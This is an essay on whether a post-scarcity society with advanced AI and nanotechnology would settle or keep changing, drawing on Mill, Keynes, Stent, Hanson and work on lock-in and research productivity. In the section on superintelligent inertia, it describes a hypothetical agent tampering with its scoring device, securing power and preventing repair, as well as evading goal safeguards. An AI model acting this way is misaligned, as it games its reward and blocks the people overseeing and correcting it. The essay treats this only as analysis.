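# Would a Post-Scarcity Society with Advanced AI and Nanotechnology Settle into a Fixed State or Keep Changing?

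## What would it mean for such a society to settle?

A post-scarcity society is one in which ordinary material goods cost almost nothing, though some things, such as status and the total supply of energy, stay limited. Writers on the long-run future usually imagine it arising from artificial intelligence that outperforms people at every task and from molecular manufacturing, which would build products by placing molecules precisely, using machines that can also copy themselves. Neither technology exists today, and experts dispute whether molecular manufacturing is feasible. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) mentions the doubters but cites two proofs of principle: the ribosome, which assembles proteins in living cells, and the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can already do a crude form of molecular manufacturing.

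If advanced AI and nanotechnology both arrive and civilisation survives, society might settle because it has nothing left to invent, because its machines protect its values from error, or because nobody can challenge whoever rules it. Or it might keep changing through competition, slow drift, or its members' continued creation of new things. Many of those members could be digital minds, which run on computers and so can be copied, stored or reset to an earlier state by anyone with access to the hardware. This makes history an uncertain guide, because every past ruler has died, while a digital ruler could be restored from a backup.

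Whether a society has settled also depends on which aspect of it we consider. A society that kept one government for a hundred thousand years but took up a new style of music every week would have settled only in its politics.

### Five things that can stop separately

Technology settles at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which no major technology is left to invent. Factories could still be busy, and people could still put old inventions to new uses.

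The distribution of power settles when the same parties keep the same ability to make others obey. That could happen under a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making agency that can prevent challenges to itself. The agency might be a dictator, an elected world government or an AI system. Power could also settle among many holders. Under defence dominance, where holding territory or resources is much easier than seizing them, a hundred rival states might each keep what they have for as long as that condition lasts.

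Values are what agents and institutions aim at. They can change because someone argues for a change and wins, or without anyone intending it. Only unintended change counts as value drift, so a society that abolishes a cruel practice after a long public debate has changed its values without drifting.

Culture covers customs, languages, arts, games and fashions, much of which can change while the underlying values stay the same. Individual experience is a separate matter, because an unchanging culture is still new to each child born into it, while an immortal might find everything familiar even in a culture that keeps producing new work.

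Technological change and changes in values are separate, but one can cause the other. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) gives the example of agriculture. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Farming brought larger groups of people to live close together, which favoured hierarchical government, and that in turn probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. Printing likewise helped Protestantism to spread. If inventions stop, this source of new values stops too, but others, such as argument or the replacement of one generation by the next, do not depend on new inventions.

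### Mill's stationary state

Economists studied a version of this problem long before AI. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill discussed the "stationary state", in which a country's capital and population no longer grow. He thought the richest countries were always on the verge of it, and would reach it very soon if people stopped improving methods of production and spare capital stopped flowing abroad to less cultivated regions.

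Mill's predecessors had dreaded the stationary state, in which wealth stops growing. Adam Smith assumed that most people would live pinched lives in it. J. R. McCulloch measured prosperity by high profits, and because growing wealth pushes profits down, he was committed to the view that prosperity must eventually end itself. Mill, however, thought the stationary state would be, on the whole, a considerable improvement on the England he lived in.

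He could think so because he held that "a stationary condition of capital and population implies no stationary state of human improvement". Moral and social progress would have as much room as before. The art of living would be more likely to improve, since people would no longer be preoccupied with getting ahead. Even technology would continue to advance, but inventions would shorten the working day instead of increasing wealth.

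Mill's stationary state holds output and population fixed but leaves technology, values and culture free to move, so a society in that state could still change a great deal. Mill also makes a bolder claim, that stopping one kind of change speeds up another. He offers no evidence for this beyond its plausibility, and he attaches two conditions to it: people must restrain population growth, and laws must keep fortunes from piling up (he suggests a cap on what any one person may inherit or receive as a gift). If those conditions aren't met, growth might stop without speeding up any other change.

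Mill also described the opposite case. In the chapter on individuality in *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that a people may progress for a time and then stop, and that it stops when it loses its individuality. His example was China, which he said had been stationary for thousands of years. This view was common among Victorians, but it describes Chinese history badly. Xiao (2019), in *John Stuart Mill and China*, groups Mill's reasons for calling China stationary into capital accumulation, the despotism of custom, and autocratic government. Mill evidently thought that China's economy, culture and politics had stopped together, whereas in the future he hoped for, only capital and population would stop growing.

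Mill's passage about Europe is more useful. He wrote that custom there "does not preclude change, provided all change together". Everyone must dress like everyone else, but the fashion may change once or twice a year. Whether such a society has settled depends on whether you look at its fashions, which keep changing, or at its rule of conformity, which stays the same.

### Rest, cycles, drift and novelty

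The terms "stable" and "changing" are also too coarse to describe the ways each of the five levels can behave over time.

The simplest way for a society to settle would be to reach a fixed point, a state that stays the same from one moment to the next. A pencil balanced on its tip is at a fixed point, but a small disturbance will topple it. An equilibrium is a state to which a system returns after small disturbances. Negative feedback brings the system back by shrinking the deviation. Positive feedback enlarges a deviation, as when the pencil starts to fall.

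An arrangement that recovers from small disturbances may still not survive a large one. It therefore helps to consider its hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it ends or changes, given that it has lasted so far. An absorbing state, such as extinction, is one that a system can enter but never leave, so its hazard rate is zero. Most things people call permanent are equilibria with a low hazard rate.

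A system can also repeat itself. Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, observes that a closed system with finitely many possible states must either get stuck in one or return to states it has already visited. But having finitely many states does not guarantee a strict cycle, in which the same states recur in the same order. If chance plays a part, the system must revisit old states but may do so in a different order, and with enough states the first repeat may be extremely far off.

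Then there is movement that never exactly repeats. It may stay within a band (bounded fluctuation) or wander without limit (unbounded drift). A small model shows what separates these two. Let x be how far an institution's aims have moved from its founding aims, in one direction or the other, and let

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise,

where the noise at each step is a random nudge with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. At every step the institution keeps a fraction a of its existing departure and picks up a new nudge. The units are arbitrary and the numbers are only an illustration.

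If many copies of the model start at x = 0, the variance V of x across them (the square of the standard deviation) follows V(t+1) = a²·V(t) + 1. If a is below 1, the variance levels off at 1/(1 − a²). With a = 0.9 that is about 5.3, so the standard deviation stays near 2.3 however long the model runs. With a = 1, nothing pulls the institution back. The variance grows by 1 at each step, so the standard deviation is 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000.

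Even a weak pull keeps the spread finite. It levels off near 7 with a = 0.99 and near 22 with a = 0.999, but with no pull (a = 1) it grows without limit. This difference is hard to see early on. After five steps the spread is about 1.9 with a = 0.9 and 2.2 with a = 1, so someone with a short record would struggle to tell a society that corrects itself from one that does not.

| Pattern | In the model | In a society |
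|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | a = 0.9, no noise: a start at 10 falls below 1 in 22 steps and heads for 0 | Officials restore the same law code after every breach |
| Repeating cycle | a = −1, no noise: 10, −10, 10, −10 | Two parties alternate in office and undo each other's laws |
| Bounded fluctuation | a = 0.9, with noise: spread stays near 2.3 | Hemlines rise and fall around the same average |
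| Unbounded drift | a = 1, with noise: spread reaches 100 after 10,000 steps | An institution's aims wander ever further from its founders' |
| Open-ended novelty | No setting produces it | New arts and sciences make further arts and sciences possible |

The last row is blank for the model because the model has no open-endedness, the capacity of a system to keep producing things that are new to an observer, without levelling off. A drifting x can reach values it has never had before, but they are all points on a line that was there from the start, so a society could drift for ever and still bore its inhabitants. The invention of music or algebra would add a new variable. Such inventions usually also have fecundity, the capacity of new things to give rise to further new things, which the model doesn't represent either.

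A long history of upheaval also doesn't prove that change will continue, as the philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball's path is unpredictable until it drops into a slot. The comparison shows that turbulence can end, but a roulette ball stops because the wheel has friction and slots, and someone would still need to show that a society has anything like them. MacAskill gives separate reasons why change might stop, including the end of ageing and of new inventions.

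### Lock-in is not stasis

Much of the worry about a settled future concerns lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define an important feature of society as locked in at some time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then, and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. These are the probabilities that an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations, while still having to treat things like the weather and the DNA of future people as chance.

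They are most concerned with global value lock-in, which greatly narrows the range of values that powerful actors might end up with. Afterwards, all of them hold values from this narrower set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will adopt values from outside it. Lock-in counts even if it lasts only millions of years, provided it makes a substantial difference to how good the long-run future is.

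Extinction is a lock-in event under this definition. In the other, odder example, many independent groups send colonists into space in different directions, and from then on no central authority can ever coordinate them. This event locks in plurality, but it determines almost nothing about what any one group will do, and it may well guarantee that the groups keep surprising each other.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) uses a different test, on which lock-in occurs when key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". This leaves unclear for whom change must be impossible. Suppose the founders of a state entrust its constitution to AI systems designed to dislike every amendment. The systems could amend it but never will. To say whether change is impossible here, one first has to decide whose options count, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject Ord's wording for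 that reason. MacAskill has the same complaint about definitions that depend on whether escape is possible, since in the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change their minds but won't.

As its three authors admit, the predictive definition does not distinguish between a ruler who rashly freezes his first idea of a good society and a society that has reflected for a very long time and would still listen to a new argument, but is unlikely to hear one that changes its mind. That distinction matters for judging whether a lock-in is good or bad. For asking only whether a society has stopped changing, the predictive definition still seems better, because it does not require anyone to decide what the rulers of a distant future "could" do.

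Neither version requires society to stop changing. Ord writes of getting "locked into a bad set of futures", and the futures in that set can involve a great deal of change. MacAskill says that a society can be locked into "a narrow range of trajectories which are themselves dynamic", such as boom-and-bust cycles. He also considers whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after the creation of superintelligence. Either regime might change so dramatically over the following centuries that no feature of it stays fixed, yet which country won could still make a lasting difference. He concludes that lock-in is a strong case of early events having predictable and very persistent effects, and that no sharp threshold separates it from weaker cases.

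The drift model can show the same thing. Suppose the institution is pulled towards some centre c instead of towards zero, with a = 0.9 as before, and a single early event sets c at either 0 or 1,000 with even odds. Nobody can predict which of the two values x will end up near until the event happens. From then on, anyone can predict x to within a few units, even though it never stops changing.

Stasis without lock-in is just as possible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recount that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was largely closed to foreigners. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government took up firearms again. The suppression was stable and long established by 1800, but its long-run future was still open because it depended on foreigners staying away.

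This is why treating lock-in and change as opposites can mislead. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in most important century*, uses "lock-in" for a world where matters such as who holds power and which ideologies dominate stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years, and "dynamism" for one where they change over decades, centuries or millennia. The contrast works for those features but does not extend to everything else in the society. Power could be locked in while art, science and private life remained highly dynamic.

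### Where the question falls among long-run futures

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and rebuilds. In a plateau, development levels off at or not far above the present human condition, while in posthumanity, technological or economic development changes that condition radically.

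He thinks the two middle families become less likely the further ahead one looks. Recurrent collapse needs a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to wipe out the species. If each cycle has some chance of ending the pattern, through further advance or extinction, the pattern will eventually end unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough. A plateau is somewhat more likely to last because it is compatible with complete stasis, for instance under a very stable government with great powers of surveillance. But something has to cause the plateau. Physical law does not seem to prevent further progress, and a decision to stop would have to bind every country and every underground movement for tens of thousands of years.

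This argument does not rule out a settled future in general, because Bostrom's plateau lies close to the condition people live in now. The society imagined here has almost certainly left that plateau. Bostrom thinks that copying human minds onto computers would be enough by itself to leave it, on grounds such as population size and life expectancy. His fourth family includes civilisations that become posthuman and never change again, as well as those that never stop changing. He also doesn't claim that everything must change at once. He notes that Francis Fukuyama's thesis that liberal democracy is the final form of government could be true even in a world that had altered human life beyond recognition.

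Baum and colleagues also use four classes: status quo trajectories, catastrophes, technological transformations, and astronomical trajectories in which civilisation spreads beyond Earth. They point out that a status quo can include change, since what continues may be the state of the world, its rate of change, or the change in that rate. World population, for example, can count as the status quo while it grows each year by a smaller proportion than before.

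For transformed and spacefaring civilisations they sketch several curves. Growth might continue without end, stop at a maximum size, stop at some date, or give way to a crash. They also allow for oscillations and mixtures. The vertical axis is a deliberately unspecified measure of a civilisation's total size, so a flat stretch would still allow everything Mill hoped for.

If a civilisation were confined to Earth, its growth would level off as it reached the limits of matter and sunlight. In space, it could keep growing by expanding outwards. But if it already gets as much as it can out of each unit of volume, and its frontier moves at some maximum speed, its size grows at most with the volume of a sphere, as the cube of elapsed time. In the long run, that is much slower than exponential growth. The old core would reach its ceiling while the frontier was still expanding. All of this would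 probably end when the last stars go dark, in about 10¹⁴ years.

A fully colonised region may not be peaceful either. The first colonists have no neighbours and can use all their resources for themselves. Once no empty space is left, Baum and colleagues expect that rival populations might divert resources to defence and conquest, and the total size of civilisation could start to fall.

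## Does abundance remove the reasons for change?

Mill hoped that people who no longer had to get ahead would turn to the art of living, but they might instead do very little. If need drives people to invent things and reorganise their societies, machines that meet every need could end change without anyone forbidding it.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that the standard of life in progressive countries would rise between four and eight times in a hundred years. He distinguished absolute needs, which we feel whatever other people have, from relative needs, which we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above our fellows. He allowed that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", since they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought people might soon meet their absolute needs well enough to prefer spending their energy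 on something other than economic gain. He thought a fifteen-hour week would satisfy most people's remaining urge to work.

Keynes expected plenty to remove one motive for change but also to set off a large change in values. People would come to see the love of money for its own sake as a kind of illness, and would drop customs kept only because they helped capital to accumulate. He also feared a general "nervous breakdown", because evolution had fitted people for the struggle for subsistence, and the idle rich of his day had mostly failed to find a substitute. He doesn't say whether values would go on changing once everyone was used to being rich.

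The forecast fifteen-hour week has not arrived. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since. If so, the forecast's failure is weak evidence of how people behave once they have enough, because most workers never received enough to find out.

The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, gives a different reason to doubt Keynes: people want more of a thing as it gets cheaper. People bought little calculation when it required a trained mathematician, but once computers made it cheap, they used it to design proteins, play video games and revive the animated film. Many people now regard music on demand and a private bedroom, once luxuries of kings, as necessities. This suggests that people's wants run out later than Keynes thought, but it doesn't show that they never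 run out, since all the evidence comes from people for whom most things still cost money.

### Stent's road to Polynesia

Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, took the argument much further in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). He thought progress would destroy the motive that produces it. Richard Dickerson and Max Delbrück, both scientists at Caltech, reviewed the book side by side. Delbrück called it bold and important, and Dickerson recommended it to people who love a good fight.

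Half the book is a history of molecular genetics. Stent describes the field moving from a romantic period, when even physicists wondered whether explaining heredity would require new laws of nature, to an academic period, when it was respectable and dull. In the other half, he sees a similar rise and fall in civilisation as a whole.

Stent's argument centers on "Faustian man", who has a strong "will to power", meaning a desire to manipulate the outside world successfully for his own ends. Where life is insecure, people need power over events to survive, and children grow up wanting it. As adults they make progress, which makes life more secure, so their own children grow up wanting power less. Stent thought this decline began in the West in the nineteenth century, when industry and liberal democracy started to give citizens some security. He expected progress to level off soon because of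 this negative feedback, in which progress weakens the desire that drives it.

Stent called his final chapter "The Road to Polynesia". He predicted that if humanity avoided war, most people would live without Faustian ambitions, free from toil and grief, with much synthetic happiness and a feeling of oneness with the universe. A few remaining strivers would do the minimum needed to keep the economy running. He saw the beats and hippies of the 1960s as early examples of this way of life. He expected the arts to end because artists had no rules of style left to loosen, and he expected science to lose much of its use once people had conquered hunger, cold and disease.

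Polynesia is an odd model for a society in which abundance leaves no reason to change. Polynesians settled much of the Pacific by long ocean voyages. On islands such as Hawaii, rival chiefs fought wars for supremacy, so a warm climate and plentiful fish evidently did not remove the desire for power.

Dickerson's main objection is that something similar has happened before. When people took up farming, around 9000 BC, one family could suddenly feed many others. He imagines a scholar of hunting who complains that the will to hunt has gone and that the young will waste their leisure. A few hunters who became farmers may have planted a crop and then idled. But the surplus also allowed other people to become full-time artisans, which led to writing and cities.

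The Neolithic example is a good reply to Stent's pessimism about what people do with leisure, but it is an imperfect test of his theory because nobody in the Neolithic had everything. As Dickerson describes it, farmers still wanted things they couldn't make themselves and traded their surplus for them, and the artisans still had to earn their food.

Dickerson also points out that farming changed little over the next ten thousand years, and that most Europeans in 1700 lived in a way an early farmer would have recognised. I think this long plateau is a bigger problem for Stent than the burst of invention before it.

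Keynes likewise found no great change in the average standard of living between 2000 BC and 1700. Life was insecure for nearly everyone then, so if insecurity were enough to produce Faustian ambition, and ambition enough to produce progress, there should have been much progress.

Stent's feedback would also work in reverse. If comfort weakened people's drive so much that the economy began to fail, life would become insecure again and the next generation would grow up more ambitious. The mechanism therefore predicts an equilibrium around some level of comfort, not a permanent end to progress. It also depends on how childhood shapes people's ambition. If AI systems did the research, technology could keep advancing even if every human stopped working, provided the AI systems still had goals that called for it.

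### What plenty cannot multiply

Keynes's relative needs would still motivate people under abundance. The economist Fred Hirsch later used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on how one's share compares with other people's. Rank is one example, since only one person can come first. Unique places are another. Molecular manufacturing could give everyone a copy of the finest house on the coast, but it could not put every copy on the same headland.

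Attention is limited too. If each mind can attend to one other mind at a time, for sixteen hours a day, the average mind receives at most sixteen hours of attention a day, whether society has a thousand members or a trillion. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe the pleasure people take in relative status as "structurally scarce".

So people in a post-scarcity society could still have plenty to compete for. Whether their rivalry would produce lasting change depends on what they compete at. Suppose a society has ten styles of hat, and its fashion leaders drop a style as soon as the crowd copies it and switch to whichever is then rarest. Old styles would keep coming back, and the society would look much the same in its thousandth year as in its tenth. This is close to Mill's picture of Europe, where people kept conforming even as fashions changed.

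If people instead win rank by proving theorems or writing operas, everyone else keeps the theorems and operas, and later generations can build on them for as long as there are new ones to find. The winners may be just as vain as the people in the hats, but this contest matters more because it leaves something behind.

Status contests can also use up wealth. Suppose two rivals take turns building monuments, and each new monument uses 10% more energy than the last. After 218 increases, a monument needs more than a billion times as much energy as the first one. The rivals then have to find another contest or take energy from somebody else.

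A society might avoid all this by changing what its members want. Shulman and Bostrom note that designers could give digital minds preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as wanting at least fourteen stars to exist. A mind with only that preference would have no reason to compete or do anything else. Designers could also make minds that enjoy applauding and want no applause in return. Status rivalry is a lasting source of change only if people keep their desire for rank and pass it on to the minds they create.

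### How population can use up abundance

Keynes assumed in his forecast that there would be no important increase in population. The economist Robin Hanson, in *This is the Dream Time*, thinks this assumption will fail in the long run. If people remain free to have as many descendants as they like, he expects most of our distant descendants to live near subsistence. Wealth per person has risen recently only because income has grown faster than population.

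Humans take decades to raise a new generation, while a digital mind needs only spare hardware to make a copy of itself that is already an adult. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime.

Suppose a society increases its energy supply a billionfold, which is roughly the gain from using the Sun's whole output instead of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Thirty doublings multiply a population by 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. After that, each member has slightly less energy than before the gain. How soon this happens depends on the doubling time, as these illustrative figures show:

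| Population doubles every | Time to use up a billionfold gain |
|---|---|
| 70 years (growth of about 1% a year) | 2,100 years |
| 25 years | 750 years |
| 1 year | 30 years |
| 1 month | 2.5 years |

Finding more energy does not help for long. A further thousandfold gain allows only ten more doublings, or ten years if numbers double annually.

Expansion into space has the same problem. If resources grow as t³, the limit for an expanding sphere, and population grows exponentially at rate g, then resources per person are proportional to t³e^(−gt), which peaks at t = 3/g. With population growth of 1% a year, the peak comes after 300 years. If population doubles every year, g is about 0.69 and the peak comes after a little over four years.

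Even a fixed population could find uses for a billionfold gain. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind can gain subjective time by paying for hardware that runs it faster. If the cost rose in proportion to speed, a mind running a million times faster would use a million times as much energy. They expect costs to rise more steeply near the limits of technology. The wish for more life is an absolute need in Keynes's sense, because it doesn't depend on outdoing others, and satisfying it could take far more resources than he imagined.

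Shulman and Bostrom think wages in a crowded digital economy could fall to the cost of running a machine, which may be too little to keep a human alive. Some people could still live on property they already owned. *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes his suggestion that most humans in such a world might be "idle rentiers", very poor but with access to anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality.

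Such a society might settle in some respects. Its population would stop growing when there was no energy for more minds, and incomes would stay near subsistence. But Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour deleting "obsolete" minds and replacing them with newer editions, so the population could turn over very quickly while better editions kept appearing.

Hanson's conclusion is almost the opposite of Stent's. In *Dreamtime Drift*, he argues that wealth cushions people against their mistakes, so rich people can live long, happy lives while acting on false beliefs. Poorer descendants would have to behave in ways that helped them survive and reproduce. If he is right, abundance allows unusual values and customs, and losing it would remove some of that variety.

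Preventing this outcome requires some limit on reproduction. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* says that universal abundance requires people to coordinate on strong limits to population growth. Voluntary restraint looks insufficient. Hanson notes that some groups within richer nations, such as the Hutterites, grow much faster than the rest, even though people in those nations generally have fewer children. If one digital mind in a billion refused to stop copying itself and its line doubled every year, after thirty years there would be as many of its copies, carrying its values, as everyone else combined.

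A law could instead require anyone who creates a mind to give it a minimum endowment. Suppose each mind must own a thousand times the energy that one person used before the billionfold gain. The population could then grow a millionfold, or about twenty doublings, after which nobody could make another copy unless an existing mind died or gave up its share. The law would still cap the population, but people would decide who uses the available places.

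Either rule has to bind everyone with the hardware to copy minds, which requires a singleton or an agreement that all the independent powers enforce. Hanson objects to such controls in *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, saying that people who want strong limits on reproduction seem willing to accept cultural drift "no matter the cost". His objection is that the limits would be bad for society, which gives no reason to think a sufficiently powerful government couldn't impose them.

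### Would a superintelligence make itself inert?

If AI systems do most of the work, society's future depends on their motives as well as ours. Telmo Menezes (2016) argues in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* that any superintelligence designed by people will eventually lose its motives unless it first becomes part of an evolutionary process.

He starts from the idea that an intelligent agent acts to maximise a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. His example is a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one gap. The agent scores 100 − n if it puts the tiles in order and −n if it does not, where n is the number of steps. In the case he considers, the shortest solution takes two steps and scores 98.

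Suppose the agent can rewrite its own utility function so that every state of the puzzle scores infinity. No solution can beat that, so the agent doesn't have to move a tile. According to Menezes, it makes the change and becomes inert. Human designers might try to block the rewrite, but he says a superintelligence can, by definition, defeat any safeguard they can think of. Evolved creatures don't become inert in this way because evolution eliminates those that do nothing to survive and reproduce.

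Menezes mistakenly compares scores from two different functions. When the agent decides whether to rewrite its goals, it still has the old ones. Under the old function, a one-step rewrite scores −1 because it leaves the tiles out of order, while solving the puzzle scores 98. The rewrite scores infinity only under the new function, which the agent has not adopted and has no reason to adopt.

Most parents would refuse a pill that made them perfectly content but indifferent to their children, because they would judge it by the love they have now. Nobody would need to keep the pill from them. Similarly, a superintelligence might be able to defeat every safeguard on its goals but have no wish to do so.

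Menezes's argument works better for an agent with a different goal. Suppose its designers wanted it to solve puzzles but built it to maximise the number its scoring device shows. Tampering with the device would then serve the agent's existing goal. The agent might still keep acting after that. If the device could show no more than 100, and the agent wanted the highest total over all future days, it would have reason to secure a power supply and stop anyone from repairing the device.

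Even if the agent finishes rewriting its function so that every outcome gets the same score, it won't necessarily become inactive. It would be indifferent between outcomes, so it would have no more reason to sit still than to shuffle the tiles forever. Menezes's argument needs a further assumption, such as a rule that the agent does nothing when all its options tie.

Menezes's conclusion about society requires more, because a whole society would stop only if the inert AI system controlled everything and nobody could restart it. Otherwise, its owners could replace it, and other systems could take over the resources it no longer used. Menezes also allows that a designed superintelligence might start an evolutionary process before it found a way to rewrite its goals.

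The reply from present goals explains why an agent would not deliberately discard goals it cares about, but damage or faulty copying could still change them by accident. Whether an agent that keeps its goal stays active depends on the goal. Menezes's puzzle-solver has nothing left to do once the tiles are in order, because every further move would lower its score. But a system built to make as many paperclips as possible, an example he borrows from Bostrom, would keep going until it ran out of matter or energy.

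## Does invention come to an end?

A society could run out of things to invent even if its people and machines never lost their drive. The laws of physics don't change, and they may permit only a limited number of useful designs. If so, each new design should take longer to find than the last.

Hanson argues in *The End of Possibility* that modern people, used to cities, travel and new technology, wrongly expect an endless supply of new options. Physics is unfinished, but he expects new discoveries in it to matter only in "incredibly unusual cases". A finite universe also can't sustain today's growth rates for a million years. He concludes that growth and invention must nearly stop, and that for trillions of years after that "possibilities will be known and fixed".

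In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that new technologies have often broken up existing power structures, and that this would stop at technological maturity because there would be no new technologies. He adds that this source of upheaval would weaken long before then, because discovery would slow as people explored more of what is possible.

### Running out of atoms

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, works out how soon growth would have to slow. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it has grown by a factor of 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. An economy that doubled every year would reach the limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every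 month within about 20.

Some readers objected that people can create more value without using more matter. Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, replies with an extremely generous example. Suppose one second of bliss is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2% a year would overtake even this total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky says 9,150 because he puts ten times too many seconds in a year, but this hardly changes the result.) The example makes endless growth very hard to believe, though he admits it doesn't prove such growth impossible.

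But this limit applies to output, and a society could keep inventing after its output stopped growing, as Mill expected. Showing that invention also stops requires looking at the designs themselves.

The number of possible designs is finite, but nobody will ever be able to try them all. Proteins, for example, are chains built from 20 standard amino acids, so a chain of 100 can take 20¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10¹³⁰. If every atom in the galaxy could test a billion of these a second until the last stars went dark, together they would test only about 10¹⁰⁰.

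Improvement can run out much sooner. A solar panel can't deliver more energy than falls on it, and no message can travel faster than light. Suppose a device works at a millionth of its physical limit, and we count an improvement as important only if it raises performance by at least 1%. The device can then have at most 1,388 important improvements, because 1,389 increases of 1% would multiply its performance by more than a million. After that, inventors could keep producing different designs forever, but the designs would all do the job about equally well.

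The case for an end to invention therefore also depends on the number of jobs worth doing being finite, a premise Hanson doesn't defend. A society that kept thinking of new jobs could start each one at a millionth of the limit and have room to improve.

### How quickly research gets harder

Economists describe the slowing of discovery with an idea-production equation:

growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

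Here A is the level of technology and S is research effort, measured as the number of researchers or the number a research budget could hire. The constant α sets how much percentage growth in A each researcher produces when A equals 1. The exponent β measures how steeply research gets harder as technology advances. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage growth forever. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth they produce.

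*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures this decline using research productivity, which is the growth rate in each field divided by the research effort behind it. The density of transistors on computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity for the whole American economy using the growth of total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. They found that since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Research productivity had halved every 13 years on average, so the country had to double its research effort that often just to keep growing at the same rate.

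They estimate β at 3.4 for the economy and only 0.2 for chips. The estimate for chips is lower, even though research productivity has fallen faster there (6.8% a year, against 5.3% for the economy), because chip technology advanced by about 35% a year. Each step forward therefore made the next one only slightly harder. For corn, β was 4.5 or 7.2, depending on how they measured research. Cotton was a partial exception, since research on it got easier by one of the two measures they used.

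These figures concern percentage growth, and some economists dispute whether that is the right test. An essay published by the OECD uses corn to explain the disagreement. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields rose from about 100 bushels per acre to about 150, the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1%. By Bloom and colleagues' definition, ideas became harder to find, although the same research effort still added the same amount of corn each year.

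Even if β is as high as they estimate, the equation sets no upper limit on A. With a fixed number of researchers, A keeps doubling, but each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. This table assumes that the number of researchers stays fixed and that technology starts out improving at an illustrative rate of 1.5% a year.

| β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
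| 0.2 | 50 years | 57 years | 65 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 67 years | 133 years | 267 years | 533 years |
| 3.4 | 187 years | 2,000 years | 21,000 years | 220,000 years |

In the last row, someone who lived for 80 years during the third doubling would see technology improve by about 0.3%, so invention would seem to them to have ended.

*Draft for comment*, an essay on Bloom and colleagues' paper, rightly says that ideas getting harder to find doesn't by itself imply stagnation. Technology can still grow at a constant rate if research effort grows β times as fast as technology does. That is roughly what happened in the twentieth century, but research effort can't grow exponentially for ever, for the same reason that output can't. If the number of researchers instead grew in proportion to the volume of an expanding sphere, and they could share results instantly, a β of 3.4 would let the level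 of technology rise slightly faster than in proportion to elapsed time, though its percentage growth rate would still fall towards zero.

### Can automated research make up the difference?

Research effort has grown mainly because more people became researchers. If AI systems can do research, better technology could supply the extra researchers itself.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how this changes the equation. Let A now measure the efficiency of AI software, and let C be the computing power available for research. The effective number of AI researchers is then C × A. Putting this in place of S gives

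growth rate of A = α × C × A^(1−β)

If C is constant, growth speeds up as A rises when β is below 1 and slows down when β is above 1. Ord's full version also allows for researchers getting in each other's way, which makes the condition for acceleration stricter.

The estimate for chips is well below this threshold and the estimate for the whole economy is well above it, so we can't use either to predict what will happen in AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written partly by researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, has the best recent evidence. It cites estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the returns to research effort in three subfields of AI. These returns have to exceed 1 for fully automated research to accelerate. If they stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within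 about a year and a half.

Several things could get in the way. Chan and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether experiments would need ever more computing power, and they have no direct evidence on how much slow steps, such as training runs of three months or more, would hold progress back. They also say the gains from automation haven't yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. Anthropic reports that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. This is the company's own figure, and it measures the share of work done, not whether discoveries are getting easier.

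Other fields may accelerate less than software. An AI agent can change code and test it almost at once, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Still, a large enough increase in effort could make up for very steep diminishing returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, applies an idea-production equation to the whole economy. In this model, ten years of rapidly growing AI research makes the level of technology about 50 times higher, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

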